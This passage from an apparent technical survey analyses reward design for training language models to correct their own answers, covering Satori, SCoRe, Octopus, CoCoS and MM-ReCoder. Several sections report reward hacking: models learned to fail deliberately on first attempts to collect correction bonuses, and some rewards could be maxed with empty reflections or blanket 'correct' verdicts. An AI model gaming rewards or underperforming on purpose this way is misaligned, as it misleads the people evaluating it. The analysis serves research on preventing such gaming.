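| 50% | 50% | 50 points | 1 |
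| 25% | 75% | 25 points | 3 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 points | 9 |
| 5% | 95% | 5 points | 19 |

For example, suppose a check flags 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones, so a wrong solution is four times as likely to be flagged as a right one. Suppose also that revising always turns a wrong solution right and a right one wrong. In balanced training, revising every flagged solution raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. On a test where only 10 of 100 solutions are wrong, the same rule fixes 8 solutions and breaks 18, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

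This example is pessimistic, because a model that reworks a correct solution often reaches the same answer. If revising breaks one in ten correct solutions and fixes half of the incorrect ones, the threshold falls from 9 to 1.8. Revising the flagged solutions would then raise test accuracy from 90% to 92.2%. A model trained on balanced data may therefore revise too readily, but how much this matters depends on how often its revisions break correct solutions.

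Two features of Satori also reduce the mismatch. First, one third of its training attempts start from the problem alone, so correct and incorrect partial solutions occur as often as the model naturally produces them. Second, the model writes the *reflect* token itself at test time. If it does so mainly when something looks wrong, mistakes will be more common at those points than in its work as a whole.

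### Balance within a group of attempts

GRPO needs a different kind of balance. It compares attempts from the same starting state, and it learns most when about half of them succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a correct one is on average 1 − p above the baseline and a wrong one p below it. The average size of the advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is then

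$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.18 when p is 0.9, and 0.02 when p is 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the decline less steep, with values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, but the peak is still at p = 0.5.

A group whose attempts all succeed or all fail provides no training signal, because its advantages are all zero. With 16 attempts per question, this happens to 19% of groups when p is 0.9 and to 85% when p is 0.99. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of questions with only correct attempts kept growing during training, which left fewer useful questions in each batch. DAPO therefore discards groups that are all correct or all incorrect and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this filter to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that already had DAPO's other improvements raised its score on AIME 2024 from 42% to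 50%. The researchers report that training took about as long overall, because needing fewer steps offset the extra sampling.

Later work is less favourable to DAPO's filter. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the filter held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75, and it increased the computation needed for each step. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct responses to a question and leave the inferior ones, but DAPO removes whole groups of responses, so this can't be the reason if the researchers implemented it as published. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects more convincingly that the filter discards most of the hardest and easiest questions, which concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. It proposes making more attempts at hard questions instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the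 filter but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard questions.

For self-correction, the filter could remove many of the most useful restart states. If the model recovers from a wrong partial solution 5% of the time, 16 attempts from it will all fail 44% of the time. If the model never revises, every attempt from a wrong state fails and every attempt from a right state succeeds, so GRPO gets no training signal from either, even if the two kinds of state are balanced. Satori avoids this problem by using PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, but PPO still can't reinforce a correction that the model never makes.

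### Recombining attempts

One way to get more corrections is to assemble them from attempts the model has already made. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, do this with a method called Octopus for models that take both images and text. Without Octopus, they found that corrections were rare. When they added "Wait" to the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model from 2025, the model corrected only 0.3% of them. The share stayed below 1% after reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged correction.

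In Octopus, each response contains a complete solution, a special marker and a second complete solution. The model writes eight such responses to a question. Pairing each first solution with the second solutions from the other responses gives 56 new pairs, and the method adds eight of them to the original eight. It chooses these eight so that, where possible, half of the 16 pairs end with a correct solution, and it gives priority to pairs that go from wrong to right.

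Suppose five of the eight first solutions are right, three are wrong, and the model repeats its answer each time. The original responses contain no corrections. But any of the three wrong first solutions can be paired with any of the five right second solutions, which makes 15 possible corrections. Octopus adds three of these and five pairs that end wrongly, giving eight correct and eight incorrect endings.

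As in Satori, the update should not reinforce the mistake along with the correction. In the first stage of training, Ding and colleagues therefore update the model only on the second solution. In the second stage, they also update it on the first solution, but only if both solutions are right or both are wrong.

The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on seven benchmarks after different kinds of training. Octopus builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

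| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2% |
| GSPO, 16 attempts | 70.7% |
| Octopus without added pairs | 67.4% |
| Octopus with random pairs | 68.6% |
| Octopus | 71.7% |

Choosing the pairs accounts for 3.1 points, while adding random pairs accounts for 1.2. However, the selection both balances correct and incorrect endings and favours corrections, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The gain over GSPO with 16 real attempts is only one point, although Octopus took 28% less time per training step because it generated half as many responses.

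These corrections are also artificial, because the model wrote each second solution after a different first solution and can't have been responding to the mistake that now comes before it. This may teach the model to solve the problem again from scratch rather than to find the mistake. Ding and colleagues show one case, though, in which the trained model seems to do both. Asked to count the years in which a percentage was above 4, it left out 2010, at 4.1%, then recounted and missed it again. After the marker, its second solution included 2010 and noted that it had been overlooked earlier.

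### Using a stronger model's failures

Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRL*, use only incorrect solutions, but take them from a stronger model. They collected 69,000 failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at mathematics problems. During training, the smaller model attempts each problem eight times. For the first 50 steps, the prompt for four of these attempts includes a failed solution and an instruction to learn from it but avoid its errors. The other four prompts contain only the problem. The number of prompts with a failed solution then gradually falls to zero, so that the model ends up solving problems without help.

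The method can also provide some of the balance that GRPO needs. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 5% of the time on its own and 25% of the time after reading a failed solution. Eight unaided attempts will all fail 66% of the time. If four of the eight include the failed solution, the chance that all of them fail drops to 26%, which leaves many more groups with a success to learn from.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, an older open model, ReflectRL raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% with GRPO to 42.4%. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, Minerva, which rose from 19.1% to 37.5%, while both methods scored 77.2% on MATH-500. The gains outside mathematics are also hard to interpret. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 65.4%, but 22.5% is slightly worse than guessing among four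 options. The GRPO-trained model may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form.

Bi and colleagues measured how much reading a failed attempt changed the model's success rate on hard problems, and found that the effect depended on which model had written the attempt. DeepSeek-R1's failures helped a great deal, and helped more as training went on. The model's own failures helped only a little, and a weaker model's failures hurt. DeepSeek-R1's attempts usually contained more correct reasoning before the first mistake, so part of the benefit came from having a good start to build on. Correct solutions from an expert model helped early in training, but the model being trained then drifted far from its starting point and its accuracy collapsed.

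Correct partial solutions may still be necessary for learning self-correction, despite that result. ReflectRL's benchmarks measure how well the model solves problems from the beginning, not how often it fixes or breaks its own answers. Every solution the model reads in training is wrong, so it gets no practice at recognising a right one. At test time it has to correct its own mistakes, which were much less useful to it in this experiment than DeepSeek-R1's.

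## Rewards for turning a wrong attempt into a right one

Restarts and balanced buffers change which states a model trains on, but with a plain outcome reward, a correct answer still gets the same reward whether or not the model corrected a mistake to reach it. Some methods therefore add a bonus when an attempt goes from wrong to right and a penalty when it goes from right to wrong. Both depend only on whether the earlier work and the final answer are correct, so a checker can compute them without looking at the reasoning.

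### Satori's reward

Shen and colleagues add up three terms at the end of each attempt:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + s + r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The first term is 0 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second, s, is a score between 0 and 1 from a separate model trained to rate right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. Shen and colleagues added it because right answers are rare early in training, and the score can still separate better attempts from worse ones when all fail. The third term, the reflection bonus, is 0.5 if the attempt starts from the negative buffer and ends right, −0.5 if it starts from the positive buffer and ends wrong, and 0 otherwise.

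| Start of the attempt | Final answer | Correctness | Bonus | Total without learned score | Total with learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Problem alone | Wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 to 0 |
| Negative buffer | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Negative buffer | Wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 to 0 |
| Positive buffer | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
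| Positive buffer | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

Leaving the learned score aside, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one from the problem alone, and 1.5 more from either buffer. Only this gap affects what the model learns. Suppose a right answer from some state earns R, a wrong one earns W, and the model succeeds with probability p. Its expected reward is W + p(R − W). Training can change only p, so the expected update from that state is

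$$\nabla J = (R - W)\,\nabla p$$

The bonus therefore makes the update from a restart state 1.5 times as large without changing its direction, although PPO's clipping and errors in its value model make this approximate. In the remainder problem, the bonus raises the advantage of a recovery from the state with a 5% chance of success from 0.95 to 1.425.

The bonus for fixing a wrong attempt and the penalty for breaking a right one have the same effect. Adding 0.5 to the reward for right answers from the positive buffer, instead of deducting 0.5 for wrong ones, would produce the same expected update. Both buffers get the same factor of 1.5, so the bonus doesn't bias the model towards revising its attempt or keeping it.

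It doesn't reward reflective text either, despite its name. A model that ignores the stored steps and solves the problem from scratch gets the same reward as one that finds and explains the mistake.

The effect is also modest. Two thirds of Satori's starting states come from the buffers. If all states otherwise count equally, multiplying the weight of these by 1.5 raises their share of the update from 67% to 75%. Shen and colleagues could have achieved the same increase by drawing restart states more often. The learned score shrinks the effect further. If it gave every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, the reward gap between right and wrong answers would be 2 when starting from the problem alone and 2.5 when starting from the buffers, a ratio of 1.25 instead of 1.5.

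### Why GRPO would cancel the bonus

With GRPO, this bonus would have no effect at all. Suppose a group of attempts starts from the same restart state and a share p̂ of them succeed. A right answer is (1 − p̂)(R − W) above the group's mean, and the group's standard deviation is (R − W) times √(p̂(1 − p̂)). Dividing one by the other gives

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{(1-\hat p)(R-W)}{(R-W)\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}$$

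and the gap drops out. For example, if one of four attempts from the negative buffer succeeds, the rewards are 0.5, −1, −1 and −1. The mean is −0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.65, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73. That is exactly what one success in four got earlier with rewards of 1 and 0.

Satori avoids this by using PPO. Dr. GRPO would also keep the bonus, because it drops the division. If the learned score were added to GRPO, the bonus would no longer cancel exactly, but most of it would still disappear.

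### The bonus ablation

Compared with the version with restarts only, Satori with the bonus solved about 6 more problems on MATH500, 2 more on AMC 2023 and 1 more on AIME 2024, but about 16 fewer on OlympiadBench and 5 fewer on GSM8K. Overall, it solved about 12 fewer of the 2,563 problems, a difference of roughly half a standard error.

Shen and colleagues read the result differently, writing that without the bonus, performance "slightly degrades" on the challenging benchmarks AMC and AIME. But this claim rests on three problems out of 70. On OlympiadBench, which also consists of competition problems and has almost ten times as many, the model did better without the bonus. The experiment found no clear effect, as one might expect from a change that only gives restart states somewhat more weight.

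Shen and colleagues don't report how often the two versions corrected wrong answers or made right ones wrong, so the bonus may still have improved correction without improving accuracy.

Removing the learned score had a slightly larger effect. With the score, Satori solved 14 more problems on MATH500, about 2 more on OlympiadBench, 2 more on AMC and 1 more on AIME than without it, but about 5 fewer on GSM8K. Only the MATH500 gain exceeds one standard error.

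### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe to prevent the behaviour collapse they had seen with plain outcome reward. The training has two stages.

Stage I rewards only the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_2 - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

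Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for a first attempt at problem x have moved from those of the original model. Its weight, β₂, is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming, or 10 and 25 times the weight of the ordinary penalty on drift.

This stage postpones improving first attempts, so the model can raise its reward only by writing second attempts that differ from the first and are more often right. It then enters Stage II already making some successful corrections, which further training can reinforce.

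Stage II trains both attempts. The first earns r₁, its own correctness. The second earns its correctness plus a bonus for progress:

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1 and used 10, according to their appendix. The second attempt therefore receives a reward of 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for failing again, and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

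### What SCoRe achieved

The two models in the table are older Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Flash was tested on mathematics with MATH500. Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested on HumanEval, another such set with 164 problems.

| Test and model | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
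| MATH500, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

On mathematics, the trained model's second attempt fixed 29 wrong answers and broke 7 right ones, a difference too large to be chance. That is a net gain of 22 problems, compared with a net loss of 56 for the untrained model. Of this 78-problem improvement, 72 came from breaking fewer right answers and only 6 from fixing more wrong ones, partly because the trained model's better first attempts left fewer mistakes to fix.

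The programming results are better evidence that the model learned to correct itself. After training, it fixed 25 wrong answers, up from 13, and broke 5 correct ones, down from 8, while its first attempts stayed about as good as before. The SCoRe model repaired another model's programs about as well as the Pair-SFT model (60.6% against 59.8%), but unlike the Pair-SFT model, it also improved its own programs.

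Revising an answer takes as much compute as making a fresh attempt, so it ought to be more useful. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on mathematics by taking a vote among the model's answers. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 solutions and one revision of each raised it by 10.5. Further rounds of revision helped only slightly before accuracy levelled off, perhaps because SCoRe trained the model on just two attempts per problem.

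### The ablations of SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and tested the result on MATH500.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 22 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | 11 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 13 |
| STaR fine-tuning instead of Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | 11 |

The model solved 9 fewer problems at the second attempt without the bonus, and 15 fewer without Stage I. With 500 test problems, the standard error of such a difference is about 15, so the table is weak evidence that Stage I matters and weaker evidence that the bonus does. The version without the bonus still solved 13 more problems at the second attempt than at the first, so a model that has been through Stage I doesn't seem to need the bonus to correct itself.

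Like restarts, Stage I can strengthen revision but may not be able to create it. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied Stage I to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The penalty on the first attempt grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. This model hardly revises. When its second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues suggest that when the two attempts are almost the same text, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing. To test this, they fine-tuned the model to write second programs that differed from the first, and Stage I then ran without collapsing.

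### When failing first pays

A bonus for improvement creates an obvious temptation, because the easiest way to improve is to start badly. Whether training encourages this depends on which text gets credit for the bonus. Adding up everything that SCoRe's two attempts earn in Stage II gives

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1+\alpha)\,r_2 + (1-\alpha)\,r_1$$

A model earns 2 for two right answers and 1 + α for a wrong answer followed by a right one. If α is above 1, a model that knows the answer would earn more by getting it wrong first. With Kumar and colleagues' value of 10, it would earn 11 instead of 2.

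SCoRe avoids this because, according to the appendix, its update credits each attempt only with its own immediate reward rather than the total. The first attempt is reinforced by r₁ alone, so a deliberate mistake there can only lower its reward.

Because of the same choice, the term −αr₁ has no effect on the expected update. r₁ is already settled when the model writes its second attempt, so the term works like a baseline. The update then depends on the gap in reward between a right and a wrong second answer, which is 11 whether the first answer was wrong (11 against 0) or right (1 against −10). On average, the bonus therefore gives every second attempt 11 times its normal weight, much as Satori's bonus gives every restart 1.5 times. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as emphasising only attempts that change from right to wrong or the reverse, which is true of individual rewards but not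 of the average effect.

Kumar and colleagues also tried passing some credit back to the first attempt, with α set to 1. The first attempt received its own reward plus 0.8 times the second attempt's reward, including the bonus, for a total of 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂. Two right answers therefore earned the first attempt 1.8, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earned it 1.6, so the model had no incentive to fail on purpose. It collapsed into leaving its answers unchanged, as it had with plain outcome reward. With the same 0.8 factor, deliberate failure would earn more only if α exceeded 1.25, so this run doesn't show what would have happened with α at 10.

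### Models that learned to fail first

In other experiments, the first answer did get credit for the bonus. Ding and colleagues, who developed Octopus, tried a reward from SRPO, the multimodal method whose warm-up resembles Satori's. The reward is 1 for going from wrong to right, 0.75 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice, and −0.25 for going from right to wrong. Their model writes both solutions in one response, and the algorithm gives the whole response a single advantage, so a wrong first solution shares the credit for the correction that follows.

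After about 200 training steps, the model began to make mistakes on purpose. In one example from Ding and colleagues, the model reasons correctly but gives a wrong first answer, then makes a trivial correction. Training became unstable, and the model's general reasoning ability eventually got worse. A plain outcome reward did not cause these problems, but the first and corrected answers were nearly equal in accuracy throughout training, so the model did not learn to correct itself.

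Ding and colleagues solved the problem by keeping the reward but leaving the first solution out of the update in the first stage of Octopus. This stage also has a penalty that keeps the first solution close to the starting model's. The second solution then gradually became more accurate than the first. Skipping this stage lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 71.7% to 69.8%. But the four rewards equal r₂ − 0.25r₁, so once the first solution is out of the update, they differ from a plain correctness reward only by an amount that the second solution can't change. The improvement probably comes more from leaving out the first solution, and from Octopus's recombined pairs, than from the extra quarter point for a correction.

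Cho and colleagues varied the size of the incentive. Their method, CoCoS, trains both attempts on the reward

$$r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. With γ at 0, the reward is simply the improvement, and the model often made its first program worse on purpose. With γ at 1, only the second program counts, and the model did not learn to correct itself. Cho and colleagues settled on 0.5.

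Even at 0.5, being right twice earns 0.5 and failing first earns 1, so it is not obvious why this setting worked. The fix and break rates suggest an answer. For a model that isn't failing on purpose, an extra point of first-attempt accuracy raises second-attempt accuracy by 1 − f − b points. If programs are simply right or wrong, its net effect on the reward is

$$(1 - f - b) - (1 - \gamma) = \gamma - f - b$$

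Better first attempts therefore raise the average reward as long as γ is larger than the sum of the two rates. The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B fixed 20% of its wrong programs and broke 4% of its right ones, for a sum of 0.24, well below a γ of 0.5. With γ at 0, better first attempts never raise the average reward.

This protects against gradual decline but not against deliberate failure. A model that withholds a correct answer on its first attempt can give it on the second, so its fix rate on those problems is close to 100%. Ding and colleagues' model learned to do this even though their reward, which corresponds to γ = 0.75, gives a weaker incentive to fail than Cho and colleagues' does. The model had 8 billion parameters, which may have made it more capable of withholding answers.

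On MBPP, CoCoS raised accuracy from 45.0% at the first attempt to 54.2% at the second, while a version that trained only the second attempt went from 46.4% to 48.6%. Crediting the first attempt can therefore help, at least in this small model. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, however, the version that trained only the second attempt gained more from revising, 19 points compared with 12 for CoCoS, but it started so much lower that it still finished behind, at 55.4% against 60.4%.

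### Putting the mistake in the prompt

Another way to remove the incentive to plant mistakes is to reward improvement over work that the model cannot change. Satori does this with its restart states, where the mistake is already in the prompt when the attempt begins. An attempt that starts from the problem alone earns no bonus for self-correction, so the model gains nothing by making a mistake on purpose.

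*COBALT* (2026), a method for writing programs over several attempts, also puts earlier programs in the prompt. It rewards the model according to whether the new program passes more or fewer tests than the earlier ones. A separate term for correctness gives 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none. COBALT uses these steps because rewards proportional to the tests passed had led models to keep writing partly correct programs. Cho and colleagues, however, use a proportional reward and found that it worked better than an all-or-nothing one (54.2% against 51.2% at the second attempt on MBPP).

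*COBALT* limits the total reward to the range from −1 to 1, and a program that passes every test already earns 1 for correctness. The bonus therefore affects only programs that still fail some tests or have lost points for their format. Complete repairs are the corrections that matter most, but without a format penalty they earn no more than programs that were right all along.

### MM-ReCoder

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these choices. Its 7-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen2.5-VL, is given a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. The model then receives the chart its code produced, or an error message, and writes a second version. This outside feedback makes the task easier than intrinsic self-correction.

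For an attempt whose two versions score R₁ and R₂ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$R_2 + \gamma R_1 + \eta \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_2 > R_1]$$

The last term adds a fixed bonus η for any improvement, whereas SCoRe's bonus grows with its size. Here γ is the weight on the first version.

They trained the model in two ways. In *full-trajectory* training, GRPO compares eight complete attempts and updates both versions of the code. In *shared-first-turn* training, the model writes one first version and eight different revisions of it, and the update applies only to the revisions. Because all eight revisions start from the same code, their average reward is a suitable baseline. Shared-first-turn training has much the same purpose as SCoRe's Stage I, but without a penalty to hold the first version in place.

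The table shows how closely the charts matched the originals in type, layout, text and colour, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of cases in which the second version repeated the first.

| Training | γ | η | First version | Second version | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-trajectory | 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 47% |
| Full-trajectory | 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
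| Full-trajectory | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 56% |
| Shared-first-turn | – | – | 79.8 | 82.6 | 17% |
| Shared-first-turn, then full-trajectory | 0 | 0 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 22% |
| Shared-first-turn, then full-trajectory | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 81% |

A bonus of only 0.1 was enough to make the model fail deliberately on its first attempt. The first version's score fell to 66.7, below the model's score of 75.2 before reinforcement learning, and more than a third of the first programs did not run. The second version was no worse than without the bonus, so final accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The gain of almost 18 points between versions would even have looked like a success. Distinguishing real correction from deliberate failure also requires comparing first attempts with those of a model that was not trained with the bonus.

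Giving the first version a weight of 0.5 stopped the model from sabotaging it, but the model went back to repeating itself. In principle, it could still increase its reward by making the first version slightly worse. Lowering the first score by 0.01 would reduce the reward by 0.005 but could add a bonus of 0.1, and any reduction smaller than 0.2 that led to the bonus would give a net gain. The model improved only 2.2% of its charts, so it didn't learn to exploit this.

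The best result came from shared-first-turn training followed by full-trajectory training, with a reward for only the final version. Adding the bonus and the weight on the first version to the second stage lowered the final score from 86.0 to 83.5, and the model repeated its code 81% of the time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues explain the repetition much as the Gemini results suggest. Before reinforcement learning, the model's revisions made charts worse on average, so if the first program ran, keeping it was the safest choice. Training the revisions first changed that, and the model then kept correcting without a bonus.

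SCoRe's model also kept correcting its answers when Kumar and colleagues removed the bonus but kept Stage I. In both cases, learning to revise before training rewards the whole attempt seems to matter more than the bonus. However, one run in *MM-ReCoder* changed both the bonus and the weight on the first version in the last stage, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The corrections were modest. The best version in the table improved 12% of the charts that rendered both times and made 8% worse. The finished model, which also learned from another model's ratings of its charts, scored 83.5 at first and 84.8 after one revision. A version that Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained to write the code only once scored 84.3, so learning to revise added half a point but required writing the program twice.

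## Rewards for the reflection text itself

A model can earn the bonuses in SCoRe and Satori without examining its work. Other methods assign reward or credit to the reflective passage itself. They differ in how much the reward depends on a better answer, and the less it does, the more easily a model can earn it with empty text.

### Crediting only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, reinforce a reflection only if it leads to a successful retry. They first collect the model's failed attempts. In training, the model receives one of these attempts with a message that it failed, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. It then retries the task with the reflection in its context. If an automatic checker accepts the new answer, GRPO makes the reflection more probable. Bensal and colleagues set the advantage of all other tokens to zero, including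 those of the successful answer.

The two tasks were the Countdown game and function calling, where the model has to choose the right software tool for a request and fill in its parameters. The trained models were small open models from 2024, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows six of the ten combinations of model and task. The model retries only its wrong answers, so the fix rate is the gain in accuracy from the retry divided by the share of answers that were wrong at first.

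| Task and model | Before: first → second try | After: first → second try | Fix rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6% → 34.8% | 48.6% → 52.9% | 3% → 8% |
| Functions, Qwen2-7B | 66.4% → 69.4% | 72.2% → 77.3% | 9% → 18% |
| Functions, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% → 70.9% | 68.7% → 74.9% | 17% → 20% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% → 10.2% | 34.9% → 45.0% | 4% → 16% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% → 38.0% | 41.6% → 50.3% | 9% → 15% |
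| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% → 4.6% | 8.8% → 17.8% | 2% → 10% |

The fix rate rose in all ten cases. Second-try accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 points for function calling and 16.0 for Countdown, but first-try accuracy rose by 7.8 and 12.3 points, so most of the improvement was already there before the model reflected. On other benchmarks, most scores moved by less than a point, and Qwen2.5-7B, after training on Countdown, lost about two points on both GSM8K and MATH. These results don't support Bensal and colleagues' suggestion that learning to reflect improves reasoning in general.

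The model could also work out the answer inside the reflection and then copy it, and the method would reinforce this as strongly as a diagnosis of its mistake. Bensal and colleagues show only one trained reflection, but it is shorter and more general than the untrained model's, which is some evidence against this.

Empty reflections score poorly under this scheme because they earn reward only when the retry happens to succeed, and GRPO compares them with other reflections on the same failure. The model also can't gain reward by failing on purpose, because the failure is already in the prompt. The drawback is that the model is always told that it was wrong, in testing as well as in training, so it never has to decide whether to reflect and never risks changing a right answer to a wrong one. The results also don't include a comparison with retrying without reflection, so some of the fixes may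 come simply from having a second attempt.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a step that trains the lessons from the reflection into the model's later behaviour. It reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of up to 81% on multi-step control tasks and up to 11% on tool use. Terzolo and colleagues borrow from both this method and R3L. They keep R3L's fine-tuning on the text of the diagnosis but drop its extra weight for successful attempts.

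### Grading the verdict

A checker can grade a reflection that ends in a verdict. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to alternate between solutions and verifications. The model writes another solution after each verification that ends in "incorrect" and stops after one that ends in "correct".

One study compares an outcome-level reward with a process-level reward. The outcome-level reward is 1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, and it applies to every token of the response. The process-level reward grades each solution and verification separately. A solution earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if not, and a verification earns 1 if its verdict is correct and −1 if not. The baseline for each part is the average reward of parts with the same history, such as all those that follow one wrong solution and a verification that correctly judged it wrong.

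Suppose a model answers 1 to the remainder problem, judges that incorrect, answers 3, and judges that correct. The process-level rewards are −1, 1, 1 and 1. With the outcome-level reward, all four parts, including the wrong solution, share a single reward of 1. The process-level reward therefore gives the model no incentive to fail first, since a wrong solution only subtracts a point.

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues give their main result as a rise from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500 with 3,100 training samples. The initial fine-tuning produced all of that gain. Reinforcement learning on another 10,000 problems added a further 1.8 or 2.8 points.

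| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | Average of seven benchmarks | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.0% | 35.6% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | 81.6% | 59.3% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Then process-level reward | 83.4% | 62.0% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| Then outcome-level reward | 84.4% | 62.4% | 13.6% | 1.0% |

The fix and break rates match whole numbers of problems out of 500. After fine-tuning, the model fixed 6 of 92 wrong first answers and broke 8 of 408 right ones. Revising left it with two fewer right answers, so its 30-point gain over the base model came from better first answers. Fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, did almost as well, at 80.2%. After outcome-level training, the model fixed 12 of 88 wrong answers and broke 4 of 412 right ones, so revising now helped, but only slightly, with a net gain of eight problems. The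 weaker Qwen2-7B had more mistakes to correct, and its net gain from revising grew from 19 problems to 29 with the process-level reward and 32 with the outcome-level one.

The process-level reward also has a weakness, because it depends only on the verdict and not on the checking that led to it. If 80% of solutions are right, a model that always writes "correct" earns an average of 0.6 per verification, while one that checks the solutions and is right 75% of the time earns 0.5. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may reflect this weakness. Process-level training raised its share of true verdicts from 62% to 75%, but the share of wrong solutions it caught fell from 67% to 65%. In Qwen2-7B, however, both shares rose.

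The outcome-level reward helped both models catch more of their errors in mathematics, but not outside it. The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught 72% of its wrong answers on StrategyQA, down from 75% after fine-tuning alone, and 29% on the logic benchmark FOLIO, down from 32%. Ma and colleagues describe these declines as limited improvement.

### SRPO's reward, term by term

Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, train multimodal Qwen2.5-VL models to write a first solution, a reflection between special tags, and a second solution. The total reward is

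$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{accuracy}} + I_{\text{eff}} + I_{\text{ref}} + 0.1\, f_{\text{len}}$$

- R_format is 0.5 if the reasoning is in the required tags.
- R_accuracy is 0.5 if the first solution is right.
- I_eff, the effectiveness reward, is 0.5 if the second solution corrects a wrong first one, 0.25 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −0.25 if the second spoils a right first one.
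- I_ref is 0.25 if the reflection is in its own tags.
- f_len is at most 1 and falls off as the response gets longer or shorter than a target. The target is twice the length of the first solution.

If r₁ and r₂ are the correctness of the first and second solutions, the effectiveness reward is 0.5r₂ − 0.25r₁. Adding the 0.5r₁ for accuracy gives 0.25r₁ + 0.5r₂. Two right solutions earn 0.75, while a correction (a wrong solution followed by a right one) earns 0.5, so the model has no incentive to fail first. In the version that led Ding and colleagues' model to make mistakes on purpose, a correction earned more than two right solutions.

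Only the rewards for tags and length concern the reflection itself, and neither depends on what it says. A model can solve the problem correctly, write an empty pair of reflection tags, copy out its solution again, and earn the highest possible reward, 1.6. It earns everything for format and correctness, and it earns the full length reward because its response is almost exactly twice as long as the first solution. The formula therefore does not discourage empty reflections when the first solution is right, although Wan and colleagues write that the design discourages them.

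Their ablation on the 7-billion-parameter model gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| GRPO | 49.8% |
| SRPO | 53.5% |
| SRPO without the length reward | 53.1% |
| SRPO without the effectiveness reward | 52.0% |
| SRPO without the reflective demonstrations | 51.2% |

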